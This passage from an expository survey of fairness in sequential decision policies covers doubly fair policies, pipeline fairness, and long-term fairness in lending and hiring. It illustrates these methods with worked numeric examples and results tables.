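where R is the benefit to the person and the expectation is over the policy's actions. Both conditions also have counterfactual versions.

Suppose that, among people with the same qualifications, men have a 0.6 chance of finding work with training and 0.3 without it, while women have 0.5 and 0.2. Training everyone treats men and women alike but leaves women's chance of work 0.1 lower. Training every woman and two-thirds of the men gives both groups a 0.5 chance of work, but their probabilities of training then differ by 0.33. No policy can be doubly fair here, with equal probabilities of training and equal chances of work, because women do worse than men both with training and without it. Bian and colleagues prove that, with two actions, a doubly fair policy exists only if neither group does better than the other under both actions.

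Even when a doubly fair policy exists, it may leave both groups worse off than another policy would. Suppose women have a 0.4 chance of finding work without training, and the other numbers stay the same. The only doubly fair policy trains everyone with probability 0.5, which gives both men and women a 0.45 chance of work. Training everyone would be better for both groups, raising the chance to 0.6 for men and 0.5 for women.

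Because a doubly fair policy often doesn't exist, Bian and colleagues look for policies that can't reduce one kind of unfairness without increasing the other. Let Δ₁ be the average squared difference in action probabilities and Δ₂ the average squared difference in expected benefits. Their method picks a weight α between 0 and 1 and minimizes

max{αΔ₁, (1 − α)Δ₂}

For each of several values of α, the method selects the policy that minimises the larger of αΔ₁ and (1 − α)Δ₂. It then keeps whichever of these policies has the highest reward. In one example, three policies have (Δ₁, Δ₂) of (0, 0.7), (0.4, 0.66) and (1, 0.5). With α = 0.6, the larger values are 0.28, 0.264 and 0.6, so the method selects the second policy, which a weighted sum would not select.

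The method puts fairness before reward, so if a doubly fair policy exists, it selects that policy however low the reward. In the training example, it would choose the policy that makes everyone worse off. A designer should require a minimum benefit for each group, even if this leaves some difference between the groups.

Bian and colleagues tested the method on 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme with 179 places. Gender was the sensitive attribute, and the reward and the benefit both measured whether the applicant later worked in the start-up sector. They used an earlier method for the single-fairness policies.

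| Policy | Estimated reward | Action unfairness (Δ₁) | Outcome unfairness (Δ₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Action fairness | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Outcome fairness | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The combined method kept almost all the reward, but it left three times as much outcome unfairness as either policy trained for one kind of fairness. On the Belgian insurance data, however, it reduced outcome unfairness from 1.14 to 0.18, while a policy trained only for action fairness reduced it to 0.40.

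Frauen and colleagues had earlier drawn a similar distinction between action fairness and value fairness, which compares average benefits across whole groups. One version of value fairness limits the difference between the groups' averages, and another maximizes the average of the worst-off group. Frauen and colleagues prove that the second version can leave the most rewarding policy unchanged unless action fairness also applies, because a policy that may treat groups differently can maximize each group's average benefit separately.

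In the simulated lending data, action fairness alone widened the gap in benefits between the two groups. The unrestricted policy had an average value of 0.74 for one group and 1.46 for the other. With action fairness, the first group's value fell to 0.01 and the second group's barely changed. Also maximizing the worst-off group's value brought both groups to 0.73. This closed the gap only by halving the second group's value, since the first group was no better off than under the unrestricted policy.

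The combined rule reduced the overall value much less, from 0.137 to 0.131, on data from about 30,000 low-income adults in Oregon, where the decision was whether to offer free health insurance.

### Small gaps at several stages

Suppose applicants for a job must pass five independent stages, and at each stage one applicant has a 0.9 chance of passing and a similar applicant has a 0.8 chance. Their chances of getting the job are 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 and 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. If the constraint allows a gap of 0.1 between these applicants, every stage satisfies it, but the overall gap is about 0.26.

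If one success out of five were enough, both applicants would almost certainly succeed, and the gap would nearly disappear. Dwork and Ilvento prove that some systems where one success is enough stay fair. If a fair system of colleges gives every student at least a 0.5 chance of being accepted somewhere, adding another fair college that accepts each student with probability at least 0.5 can't break the limit. When the chances are lower, adding another chance to succeed can break it, as with people who reapply for loans.

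A limit on the overall result would fix the five-stage process. Allowing each stage a fifth of the permitted gap is always enough, because the overall gap can't exceed the sum of the gaps at the stages. But this can greatly increase the loss from the constraint. In the one-feature lending example, tightening L from 10 to 2 makes that loss 25 times as large. If all the stages assess the same thing, the employer could instead use one random threshold for all five. Each applicant would then pass every stage or none, and the two applicants' overall chances would be 0.9 and 0.8.

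Competition between decisions needs a different remedy. In the earlier advertising example, a grocery advertiser's preferences left two equally qualified people with chances of 0.1 and 0.4 of seeing a job advertisement. Dwork and Ilvento's solution is to choose an advertiser at random first and let only that one decide whether to bid. If each advertiser is equally likely to be chosen, both people see the job advertisement with probability 0.25. But the slot is then filled only 50% of the time, down from an average of 75%.

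A group constraint might not repair this kind of unfairness. Suppose advertisers of household goods outbid a job advertiser for the chance to show ads to new mothers. The job advertiser notices that it is reaching too few women and raises its bids for all women. It may then reach equal shares of men and women, but mostly by showing more ads to women without children, while new mothers still don't see the job.

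### When the later stage depends on who else was chosen

In the five-stage example, the gap grows predictably. But *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) shows that two stages can produce almost any amount of unfairness if the later decision depends on who else got through. Suppose a company hires teams and then promotes the best performer on each. Two equally good candidates have the same chance of being hired, but the company always puts one on a team with a star and the other on a team of beginners. The first may never be promoted, while the second almost always is.

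This can happen with good intentions, for example if a company makes sure that every minority employee has an experienced mentor on the team. Checking each stage separately would not reveal the problem, because the hiring probabilities are equal and the manager may compare the members of each team fairly.

The paper's solution is to give similar people similar chances of joining each kind of team, with the kinds defined by the promotion rules the company might use later. The company can then switch to any of those rules without redesigning its hiring, but it has less freedom in choosing teams.

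The company also has to decide whether to measure fairness before or after hiring. Suppose two applicants each have a 0.1 chance of being hired, and the constraint lets their overall chances of promotion differ by up to 0.05. Their chances of promotion once hired can then differ by up to 0.5, so they would probably not regard their job offers as equal.

### When decisions change later applications

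Equal treatment can widen a difference between groups over time. Suppose a repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score by 10 points and a default lowers it by 20. A lender approves half of each group, but 90% of group A's borrowers repay and only 50% of group B's do. On average, borrowers' scores rise by 7 points in group A and fall by 5 in group B.

Deng and colleagues require equal approval rates at every step. This stops the lender from accepting unequal rates now in return for higher profits later, but it doesn't protect borrowers' long-term well-being. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints can't solve this problem, which comes from a mismatch between the institution's reward and people's welfare.

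In *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, Lear and Zhang (2025) measure how much each group's qualifications, such as credit scores, improve over the whole process, and add a penalty to the objective for the squared difference between groups. They then divide that difference into three parts by comparing the actual policy with two hypothetical ones.

The first imaginary policy refuses everyone, so any remaining difference between groups comes from the environment and is called the spurious effect. Under the second policy, people move between states as they do under the actual policy, but each step counts only the improvement they would have made if refused. Comparing the two imaginary policies gives the delayed effect, which arises because the actual policy puts people in different states. Comparing the second with the actual policy gives the direct effect of the loans.

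The direct effect is connected to benefit fairness, which requires people who would gain equally from a loan to have equal chances of getting one. This requirement resembles the Lipschitz constraint with distance measured by the difference in benefit, and it leaves a similar gap between groups. Suppose some applicants gain 10 points from a loan and others gain 2, and the lender approves them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If 75% of group A's applications and 25% of group B's come from people who would gain 10 points, the average direct gain per application is 6.1 points in group A and 2.3 in group B.

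In Lear and Zhang's lending simulations, penalizing the long-term difference reduced it more than earlier methods did, while profits remained fairly competitive. Adding a penalty for benefit unfairness tended to lower profits. Training changed the direct effect much more than the delayed effect. Because the spurious effect is the same under every policy, a lender can offset it only by giving the disadvantaged group more help through its loans.

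### Comparing people by their rewards and futures

A bisimulation metric measures how differently two states behave over time. The version used by Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues defines the distance between states i and j, each of which includes a person's group, as

d(i, j) = |R(i) − R(j)| + γW(i, j)

Here R is the expected reward under the policy, γ is the weight on the next step, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of next states, measured with d. If the rewards differ by 0.1 at every step and γ is 0.9, the distance is 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1. The long-run rewards from two states can't differ by more than this distance, so a small distance between groups keeps their long-run rewards similar.

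To reduce the distance, the method compares people at matching quantiles of their groups. It adjusts the rewards and, in one version, the credit scores the lender sees. In a lending simulation, the method learned to raise the disadvantaged group's visible scores more after a repaid loan and lower them less after a default.

| Lending simulation | Lender's return | Difference in credit scores | Creditworthy people approved, advantaged group | Creditworthy people approved, disadvantaged group |
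|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,869 | 3.02 | 95% | 42% |
| PPO with the method | 3,583 | 2.24 | 100% | 100% |

The lender lost 7% of its return, and about three-quarters of the difference in credit scores remained. The approval figures are less impressive than they look, because a lender that approved everyone would also reach 100% in both groups. When repayment also depended on a hidden trait, the lender's return didn't fall. In a college admissions simulation, the share of capable applicants admitted from the disadvantaged group rose from 22% to 100%, with almost no change in return.

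There is still no general proof that this kind of training converges, because the metric and the policy depend on each other. A more basic problem for individual fairness is that the rewards measure only the lender's gains and losses. Suppose a loan earns 0.3 if repaid and loses 0.7 otherwise, and two applicants each have a 0.7 chance of repaying. The lender's expected gain is 0 whether it approves or refuses either applicant. If the decision doesn't affect later states, the bisimulation distance between the applicants is 0 even when the lender always approves one and always refuses the other. A lender that uses this metric to narrow long-term differences between groups therefore still needs a separate limit on how much action probabilities can differ between similar people.
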